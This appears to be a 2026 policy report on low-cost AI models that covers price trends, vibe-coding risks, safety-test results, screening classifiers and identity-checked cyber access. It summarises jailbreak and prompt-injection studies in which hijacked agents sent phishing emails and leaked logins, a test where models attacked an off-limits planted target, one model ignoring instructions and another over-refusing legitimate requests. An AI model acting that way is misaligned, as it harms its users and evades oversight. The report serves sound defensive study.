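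Most builders buy access to a model rather than train one, and the prediction is stronger for them. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model that a fixed sum can pay to run grows 9-fold a year. Because the computation needed to train a model well rises with the square of its size, buyers gain much faster than the leader and can soon afford the best model available.

The 9-fold rate is the slowest in Epoch AI's 2025 study of token prices, which Epoch AI has since called poor evidence. But the argument only requires a yearly rate above about 2.2, because in the equations the buyer gains on the leader in computation when the square of that rate exceeds 5. If quality-adjusted token prices are a fair substitute, the 3.4-fold fall that Zhang and colleagues estimate is fast enough. Zhu's estimate of 1.7-fold is too slow, and at that rate only diminishing returns could narrow the gap.

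Gundlach and colleagues also found that the best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens moved closer to the best model overall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. Part of this narrowing would be expected on any test with a maximum score. They also looked at small training budgets, using model size as a stand-in because they had to. Those data were inconclusive, and the gap may even have grown.

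The prediction is compatible with the rising cost of the newest models. Running the model that held the record on a test became between 3 and 18 times as expensive each year, while $20 now buys 66 times as many runs on Luna as it did on Fable 5.1. A buyer with $20 will usually be behind the newest models, and the disagreement is over how much a small lag matters.

A small difference in accuracy can matter a lot for agents, because errors accumulate. If a job has 40 steps and all must succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 67% of jobs, and one that gets 97% right completes 30%. In the paper's extension to tasks with several steps, the leader's advantage lasts longer as the number of steps grows. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, which makes the difference smaller.

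Gundlach and colleagues also assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They say they are uncertain about reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in agents, and about contests that a slightly better player usually wins. Cybersecurity is one such contest, and in CAISI's tests GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many hard challenges as either of the two cheap models.

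A model's benchmark score may matter less in ordinary programming. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension of Fable 5 as a natural experiment. It compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Most of the Fable users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. The share of their proposed changes merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

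That result offers buyers of weaker models only limited reassurance, because the merge rate is a blunt measure. Developers merged over 90% of changes even before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95% were merged by their own author, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, not that the code was good. Opus 4.8 is also far from cheap, so the result is weak evidence about people who can only afford Luna.

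If the prediction is right, limits on the largest training runs would only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues describe a "governance window" in which a few organizations have much stronger models than everyone else and can develop safety procedures before such models become common.

### The case against wide access

Wide access can cause problems even without criminals, because many new builders can't tell whether their software works. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students before a project in which agents wrote most of the code. While 61% believed they could write instructions that would get the result they wanted, only 36% believed they could judge whether the code was correct. More than half doubted that they could fix an error without help.

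Using agents may make this worse. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) describes an experiment with 59 computer science students. Those who used agents produced more than those who used a chatbot, but they understood their code less well and found it harder to extend later. The students had over five years of coding experience on average, so beginners would probably understand even less.

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programming. Agents removed almost all the failures in which a program crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong answer. A novice who relies on whether the program runs would miss most of the remaining errors. An additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model.

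Security flaws are a similar problem, since an app can work while exposing its users' data. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a warning that non-programmers could become "vulnerable developers", responsible for real software without the expertise to run it. The paper also concludes that non-professionals would struggle to make complex software by vibe coding. That conclusion has quickly become dated, as recent models score 86–92% on Vibe Code Bench, which tests web applications that a model builds from a short description. But the benchmark checks whether the applications' functions work and doesn't measure security.

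The evidence that novices' software is less secure is therefore indirect, and no study described here compares its rate of flaws with that of professional software. Demirer and colleagues found that many new apps have almost no users, which limits the harm those apps can do. That finding is less reassuring about private tools, such as a clinic's homemade booking system, which hold other people's data and never appear in an app store.

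Other people also have to deal with the extra code. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, cites a study that found novices who vibe code create more review work for maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after shared projects. Apple can automate part of its review, as 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps* reports, but volunteers have fewer options. New projects may also lack maintainers. In a small sample of open-source alternatives to commercial products, Malo and colleagues found a median of 4 contributors for newer projects and 167 for those older than ChatGPT, though the older ones had more time to attract contributors.

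People who build software without knowing how to program depend heavily on the company that sells them the model, because they can't maintain the software themselves if the model becomes unavailable or too expensive. Use of AI coding tools is also highly concentrated. Claude Code accounts for 87% of the public GitHub commits that credit an AI tool, though its real share is probably lower because it adds the credit by default.

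When Fable 5 was suspended, the developers whom Hua followed lost the model overnight, yet they opened slightly more proposed changes per day than before its release. However, most were experienced users, and 75% of their changes during the suspension named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Losing access to all of Anthropic's models would have been a much harder test. No single seller can withdraw an open-weight model, so it gives builders a fallback if they or someone they hire can switch to it.

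## Safety tests of low-cost models

Safety tests of low-cost models separately measure what a model can do and how well it refuses harmful requests and resists attack. Several cheap models have done far worse than expensive ones at refusing and resisting, but most of those comparisons are between models from different developers. Comparisons between models from the same developer give mixed results. The cheaper model is sometimes harder to attack, although OpenAI's cheapest GPT-6 model complies with adversarial requests much more often than the company's flagship.

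The attacks are of two kinds. In jailbreaking, users word a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file so that an agent that reads them acts against its user.

### CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious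 requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

DeepSeek was also behind in ability, but by much less. The best US model solved over 20% more software and cybersecurity tasks than V3.1.

Low price doesn't explain these results well. Among the US models, GPT-5 mini cost less to use than V3.1, and gpt-oss has open weights, as DeepSeek's models do. NIST's announcement gives only averages for the US models, so it doesn't show whether the cheap or open ones were weaker than the others. It also quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to look for evidence from tests with lower political stakes.

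### The hijacking competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack agents running on 13 models in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several developers took part in the research. The 41 scenarios covered coding, the use of other software tools, and control of a computer through its screen. An attack usually counted only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and its final answer to the user didn't reveal it.

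The competition hid the models' names, so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation. The table shows the success rates for five models. The last column is the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p)^50 if the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p.

| Model | Success per attempt | At least one success in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 22% |
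| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 48% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 99% |

Hijacking attempts succeeded more often against the smaller, cheaper Claude models. The success rate against Haiku was 2.6 times the rate against Opus. But the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, was 6.5 times the rate against Haiku. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 describes it as particularly effective at coding and computer use, so builders are likely to use it for the kind of work the competition covered.

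The gap between Haiku and Opus may be larger than it looks. Dziemian and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning for most models, including Opus and Sonnet, but not for Haiku, Kimi K2 or Gemini. When they later repeated successful attacks on Kimi K2, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If reasoning also protects Haiku, its attack success rate without reasoning would be higher than 1.3%.

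The 50-attempt figures are only a rough guide, because some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, about 7 of the 37 scenarios in the main results would have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. An agent running on Opus could therefore be very safe in most jobs and easy to hijack in a few.

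Participants had an easier task than real attackers would, because they could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to trigger. The success rates are therefore an upper bound for single-turn attacks, although an attacker who could adapt over several turns might do better. Coding agents had the lowest average rate, 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents using other tools.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants successfully attacked every model at least once, and that more capable models weren't always more secure. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' hijacking rates and their scores on GPQA Diamond (−0.31), which could be due to chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on that test but had very different hijacking rates. The researchers conclude that the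 developer's training matters more for resisting hijacking than the model's general ability.

The researchers also took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each one on every model. Attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44–81% of the time, but none that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. Attacks developed against the strongest models often work on weaker ones too, so a builder can't count on a weak model being safe because few people target it.

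### Cheap and expensive models from OpenAI

OpenAI publishes safety results for cheap and expensive models of the same generation, which allows a comparison within one developer. The table combines results for GPT-5.6 from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Lower figures are better.

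| Failure rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking by OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Known attacks through search and other tools | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Unwanted outcomes in office tasks | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| The same tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

Luna, the cheapest model, was the hardest for the automated attacker to hijack, while Terra, the middle model, did best on the other three measures. Safety did not improve steadily with price on any of the four measures. For Luna, telling the agent when to ask for approval cut the rate of unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, from 19.7% to 7.2%, a larger difference than changing models made.

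A lower failure rate can also reflect lower ability. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a second, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. Nearly nine out of ten of Sol's attacks succeeded, compared with half of Luna's, so Luna's lower attack rate may come partly from finding fewer opportunities. In the next generation, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never attacked the planted target. Lack of ability doesn't explain this result, because Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol.

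Among the GPT-6 models, the cheapest, Luna, has a clearer disadvantage. Its input price was a hundredth of Astra's when Luna launched. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely under refusal and resistance, and each model's score under ability.

| Test | What it measures | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | Refusal | 99.8% | 99.8% | 98.5% |
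| Adversarial requests: high-risk biology | Resistance | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Adversarial requests: severe biology | Resistance | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Adversarial requests: moderate violence | Resistance | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Adversarial requests: severe violence | Resistance | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Adversarial requests: cybersecurity | Resistance | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
| Exploiting recently disclosed flaws | Ability | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
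| Finding flaws in browser software | Ability | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |

The three models handled severe biology requests about equally well when the wording was not adversarial. With adversarial wording, Luna failed on 26% of high-risk biology requests and Astra on 3%. Luna did better than the more expensive Sol on cybersecurity. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

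Luna can also do less damage when it fails to refuse, at least in hacking, since it couldn't exploit any of the recently disclosed flaws. The difference is smaller in biology. Luna and Sol each passed OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability on two of four biology tests. On one of these, a virology troubleshooting test with a threshold of 31%, Luna scored 49.1% and Sol scored 50.6%. OpenAI treats both as High-capability models in biology and cybersecurity.

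The resistance tests leave out the automatic screening around the model. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra have added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer, but it doesn't mention Luna. It kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards for the cheaper GPT-6 models. The gap between cheap and expensive models that customers face may therefore differ from the one in the table.

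### Does price or developer explain the gap?

If low-cost models respond less safely, the cause must be something that tends to go with a low price, such as smaller size, less safety training or weaker screening, rather than the price itself. OpenAI's July price cut, for example, left GPT-5.6 Luna unchanged, so it could not have made the model easier to hijack.

The table below compares the attack success rates of pairs of models to give a rough idea of which differences matter. The rows come from different tests, so only the two numbers within a row are comparable. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures are from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports results from a Gray Swan test.

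| Pair | Main difference | Attack success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, hijacking | Size and price | 1.3% and 0.5% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, hijacking | Size and price | 2.9% and 3.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna and Astra, high-risk biology requests | Size and price | 26.2% and 2.7% | 9.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna and Astra, cybersecurity requests | Size and price | 12.5% and 8.5% | 1.5 |
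| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, hijacking | Developer | 8.5% and 1.3% | 6.5 |
| Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.5, hijacking | Developer and open weights | 4.8% and 0.5% | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, hijacking within 15 attempts | Generation | 5.5% and 2.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, hijacking within 15 attempts | Generation | 27.0% and 8.5% | 3.2 |

Resistance to hijacking varies most by developer, and a newer generation improves it more consistently than a higher price does. In the competition, for example, participants hijacked Amazon's newer Nova 2 Lite less often than its older Nova 1 Premier. For harmful requests, the GPT-6 results show that a small model can be much weaker than a large one from the same developer, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the subject.

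These are only a few pairs, and newer models may look better partly because developers train on attacks testers already know. The hijacking rate against OpenAI's automated attacker fell 18-fold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI uses that attacker in training, so the 3.2-fold fall in Gray Swan's test is a better guide. Gray Swan now repeats its competition to keep the attacks current, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

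Safety ratings also vary among low-cost Chinese models. In July 2025 the Chinese research institute CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Beijing company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium. CAICT didn't name the models behind most of its results, so the results can't show whether the smaller models did worse.

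About nine months after publishing its DeepSeek tests, CAISI found that another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, resisted agent hijacking much better. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked the model. An automated search for attacks tailored to each model needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against closed US models.

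Safety training also has to improve as cheap models become more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 describes it as the most capable Sonnet so far. The card rates the risk from the model's own misaligned behavior as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

### How well open-weight models can hack

Tests of hacking ability measure what models can do with as few refusals as possible. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July 2026, compares Moonshot's model with leading US ones. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the screening that ordinary customers of the US models face, so those customers would get less help from the models than the scores suggest.

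ExploitBench, one of the two tests, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The score includes credit for partial progress toward a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading US models, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. The leading US models produced complete attacks, which let the attacker run any code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none.

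In the second test, models attacked a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. The table shows the average progress.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable US models did so in six and seven. If the price is low enough, one success in ten can still be useful to an attacker, who can keep trying. Repeated attempts are harder on real networks because defenders may notice the failures, but the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

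UK AISI estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the leading models in hacking, down from six to ten months in 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That four-month gap is at the low end of AISI's current estimate.

CAISI found on 17 September that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security research company Irregular reached a similar conclusion in October. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the company's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*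 (2026), but it was still behind the leading models. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for legitimate users too.

### What open-weight models refuse

A model can refuse openly malicious requests and still help with the same kind of work when the request doesn't mention harm. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the answers it did give weren't necessarily useful. But GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks that had no openly malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either.

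In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the US models but fewer than the other Chinese models. Part of the gap with the US models may come from how CAISI ran the tests. It used the US models through their developers' or cloud companies' APIs, with automatic screening on, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added screening. This is a fair comparison of what users would encounter, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the models' training. Results for GLM-5.2 could differ on a host that screens requests.

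The same problem affects the comparison by Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu. They got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with Anthropic's safeguards in place. The high rates for GLM-5.3 fit CAISI's earlier findings on exploit development, but the 0% rate for Claude includes the effect of safeguards outside the model.

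People who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals. CAISI tested only what users could get from GLM-5.2 through prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. For a model that anyone can download, tests of ability are a better guide to possible harm than refusal rates.

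## What safety controls cost and what they can reach

Safety controls use computing power, delay some work and turn away some honest customers. Automatic screening now costs very little compared with running an expensive model, but it could still raise the input price of the cheapest models by half. Most controls also work only while a seller runs them, so they don't protect downloaded models. Removing dangerous material from the training data does affect downloaded copies, but when Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model's score on a hacking test fell by only about a tenth.

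### How automatic screening works

Trained refusals add almost nothing to the cost of a call, because they are part of the model, but they are fairly easy to get around. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested an Anthropic model with and without automatic screening, using jailbreaks kept out of the screening system's training data. The model refused 14% of them on its own and more than 95% with screening.

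The screen consists of two extra language models called classifiers, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer. The researchers list permitted and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. A model then generates example requests and answers for each subject to train the classifiers. To cover a new danger, the researchers change the list and retrain the classifiers. The version with the best balance of cost and protection covered only chemical weapons.

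The second classifier scores the answer after each token and stops it when the score passes a limit, because waiting for the complete answer would delay every reply. The user may already have seen the beginning by then. In one round of testing, a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Screening increased the computing needed to serve the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, or almost four in every thousand. Human testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to break an earlier prototype, which refused far more legitimate requests than this version. None found a method that worked across all ten test questions.

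### How screening became cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced the cost in stages. The first stage replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the prompt, which was harder to fool but cost 50% more. The next stage put a smaller classifier in front of it and passed on only the most suspicious traffic, roughly 10% of the total. Newer models and better software also lowered the cost at this stage.

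In the final version, a linear probe does the first check. It computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing, so it needs very little extra computation. On a model with 27 billion parameters, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to block the answer.

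The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Computing cost, older screen = 100% | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older screen, two classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
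| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

If the older screen added 23.7% to the cost of serving a model, the newest would add about 0.8%. This figure is rough because the screens in the two papers guarded different models.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%, about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured for the older type of screen. They also compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which suggests an almost eightfold improvement, but that comparison is not like for like. All these rates include any refusals that were correct.

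Even a low refusal rate can interrupt agents, because they make many calls. If each call had an independent 0.05% chance of being refused, about 2% of 40-call runs would include a refusal. At 0.38%, about 14% would. In practice, refusals cluster by subject, so a chemistry laboratory's agent could meet many even if a shop's website agent might never meet one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

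The evidence that the newest screen is also the strongest is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older screen's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about one time in nine by chance. Experts outside the paid testing program did find jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the third system in the table, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Jailbreaks may also make the model's answers worse. Two methods that work against the older screen cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

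### Screening a ten-cent model

A screen that costs $0.05 per million tokens adds 2.5% to the price of a model that sells for $2 per million, but 50% to the price of one that sells for $0.10, the input price of GPT-6 Luna.

The $0.05 is an assumption, but a realistic one. Haiku 4.5 sells for $1 per million input tokens, and a classifier built from it should cost about as much to run. If 5.5% of the text reaches that classifier, and the probe costs almost nothing, the overhead is:

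screening overhead = share of text passed on × classifier's price / guarded model's price

Screening a million tokens then costs about 5.5 cents at posted prices, and somewhat less at the seller's own cost. The 0.8% overhead therefore applies to a large model, and the same classifier would still be expensive to run in front of Luna.

But the classifier is itself a language model, so it can become cheaper too. The last column shows the overhead if a classifier as cheap as Luna could do the second check.

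| Model guarded | Input price | Screen at $0.05 | Luna-priced classifier reading 5.5% of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | 50% | 5.5% |

It is uncertain whether a classifier that cheap would be good enough. Cunningham and colleagues tested two classifiers, and the smaller one stopped fewer attacks than the one built from Haiku 4.5. Screening for several dangers, such as hacking and chemical weapons, might also require a more capable classifier.

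The cost of screening an agent depends on whether the screen can reuse earlier work, as the model does. The 40-call run contains 88,500 tokens, not counting text resent in later calls. Screening each token once at $0.05 per million costs 0.4 cents, which adds 12% to the bill on Luna and less than 1% on Sol. If the screen had to reread the whole prompt at every call, it would process 1.98 million tokens for about ten cents, more than two and a half times what the run costs on Luna.

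The cost of human review is harder to reduce. Suppose a screen flags one call in 2,000 and each flag takes a dollar's worth of a person's time to review. Review then adds an average of $0.0005 per call, which is 4% of the cost of an average call in the Sol run and 53% in the Luna run. A seller of very cheap tokens would have to review only a small sample of flags or leave most decisions to software.

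### Identity checks and tiered access

Screening works poorly where the same request can be harmless or criminal. A request to test whether a flaw is exploitable might come from the system's owner or an intruder, and the text often doesn't show which. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore apply strict safeguards by default and relax them for customers who prove who they are. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the company's principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards."

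The table summarizes OpenAI's Daybreak program and the tiers in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business check; for organizations, multi-factor login and API keys replaced weekly |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of security work, background checks, company-controlled devices; up to 75 users |
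| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Review in collaboration with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | For individuals, a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Separate approval and stronger verification |

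Individuals who apply for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must also show government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved customers still face restrictions. Anthropic bans mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks in every tier, and OpenAI keeps the relaxed settings off until the customer turns them on for a request.

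OpenAI's rules seem to depend more on a model's ability than on its price. Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, but they need Red approval on GPT-6.2 Sol, which has the same input and output prices as GPT-6 Sol.

These checks delay honest customers. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team reviews. To qualify, a small testing firm without recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tier at either company. Approved customers may still be blocked by mistake.

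Some businesses can't use the programs. OpenAI bars Daybreak from customer-facing products and directs firms that make them to a separate partner program. Anthropic lets approved firms do security work for clients, but doesn't yet accept products in which the client can prompt the model. A start-up selling a security agent that its customers direct would have to accept the standard safeguards or use another company's model.

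An applicant's location and customers can also affect access. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment among the reasons for rejection, along with the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It also says Anthropic will be more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI is tightening its limits on high-risk organizations and countries, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Under such rules, honest researchers in some countries may have no way to qualify.

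Unlike screening, an identity check is mostly a cost per customer. At an assumed $2, a check would cost the seller as much as the price of 53 of the 40-call runs on Luna, or about one on Claude Fable 5.2. For a customer who spends $20 a month, it would be 10% of the first month's bill but less than 1% of the first year's. Low prices make such checks hard to justify for customers who spend only a few cents, who may include people trying a model for the first time.

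A verified identity also doesn't guarantee honest use, because a criminal can steal or borrow an approved account and an employee can misuse one. OpenAI writes in *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep other safeguards in place. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it store their data for monitoring, but some organizations with an existing exemption can take part without this, which leaves less evidence if someone misuses their access.

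Identity checks are most useful for abilities that open-weight models don't have. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, tried to develop exploits for British and American testers without any proof of authorization, so an attacker who needs nothing more capable can avoid identity checks by using it. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking, which is roughly how long an identity check can keep a new hacking ability from someone willing to use an open model.

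### Who pays under price competition

Screening mostly benefits the people whom misuse could harm, while the seller and its customers bear the cost. Customers with no interest in weapons or hacking get no added benefit from a screened model, and it sometimes wrongly refuses their requests. A seller that skips screening can charge less or keep a larger margin.

In Zhang and colleagues' marketplace estimates, a 1% higher price went with roughly 0.7–2% less use, depending on the method. By those estimates, a seller that passed on the 12% that screening adds to the Luna run while its rivals didn't screen would lose about 8–20% of its volume. With a 50% price increase, it would lose between a quarter and more than half. The seller could absorb the cost instead, but by the chip-hour estimate, GPT-6 Luna's output price may only just cover chip rental.

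The main counterargument is that misuse can also cost the seller money, through lawsuits, lost customers and government action. The US directive that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days shows how much business a seller can lose when a government steps in, whatever the reason. A developer that earns billions from other products has a strong interest in preventing its cheapest model from causing a scandal, even if that model earns little.

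Sellers can pass some of this risk on to customers. OpenAI's contract for approved security access requires customers who break its terms to cover what OpenAI owes third parties as a result, with no limit on the amount. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. The liability gives a large security firm a good reason to supervise its staff. It is of little use against criminals, who are unlikely to pay, or when no one can trace the damage to a user.

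So far, large developers have not dropped safety controls to compete on price. OpenAI introduced its security-key requirement in the same autumn as its September price cuts, and kept the GPT-5.6 safeguards on the cheaper GPT-6 models. Anthropic added its three tiers in October, two weeks after releasing Opus 5.5 at a lower price than its predecessor. The pressure to drop controls should be stronger on a small host that sells the same open-weight model as ten competitors, since it has less reputation to lose and few ways to stand out besides price. A law requiring all sellers to apply the screen would remove the advantage of skipping it, but would be hard to enforce against someone running a private copy.

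### Hosts and downloaded copies

Downloading a model's weights doesn't install the seller's screening. Even a probe, which reads numbers from inside the model, works only if whoever runs the model connects it and acts on the result. The developer can publish a good screen with the weights, but a malicious user can leave it out.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a restrictive license, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Such terms can influence companies that have assets and a public address, but they can't physically stop anyone who has the files from breaking them.

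Size is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters. Storing them at half a byte each would take the memory of 18 H100 chips, which would rent for about $54 an hour at $3 per chip. A criminal group could afford that, but a casual user would find it inconvenient and is more likely to use a host. Hosts' policies therefore still affect many users of the largest open models.

Providers' policies differ enough to distort safety tests. In an audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that some refusal results reflected the provider's filters as well as the model. The audit's measures of misaligned behavior and persuasion also differed several-fold between two configurations. A buyer can't assume that a published refusal rate will hold on another host.

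Privacy also limits monitoring. Sacra reports that American hosts offer Kimi K3 without keeping customers' data, which appeals to many businesses. A host that keeps no data can still block a request as it arrives, but it can't later search weeks of small requests for a pattern.

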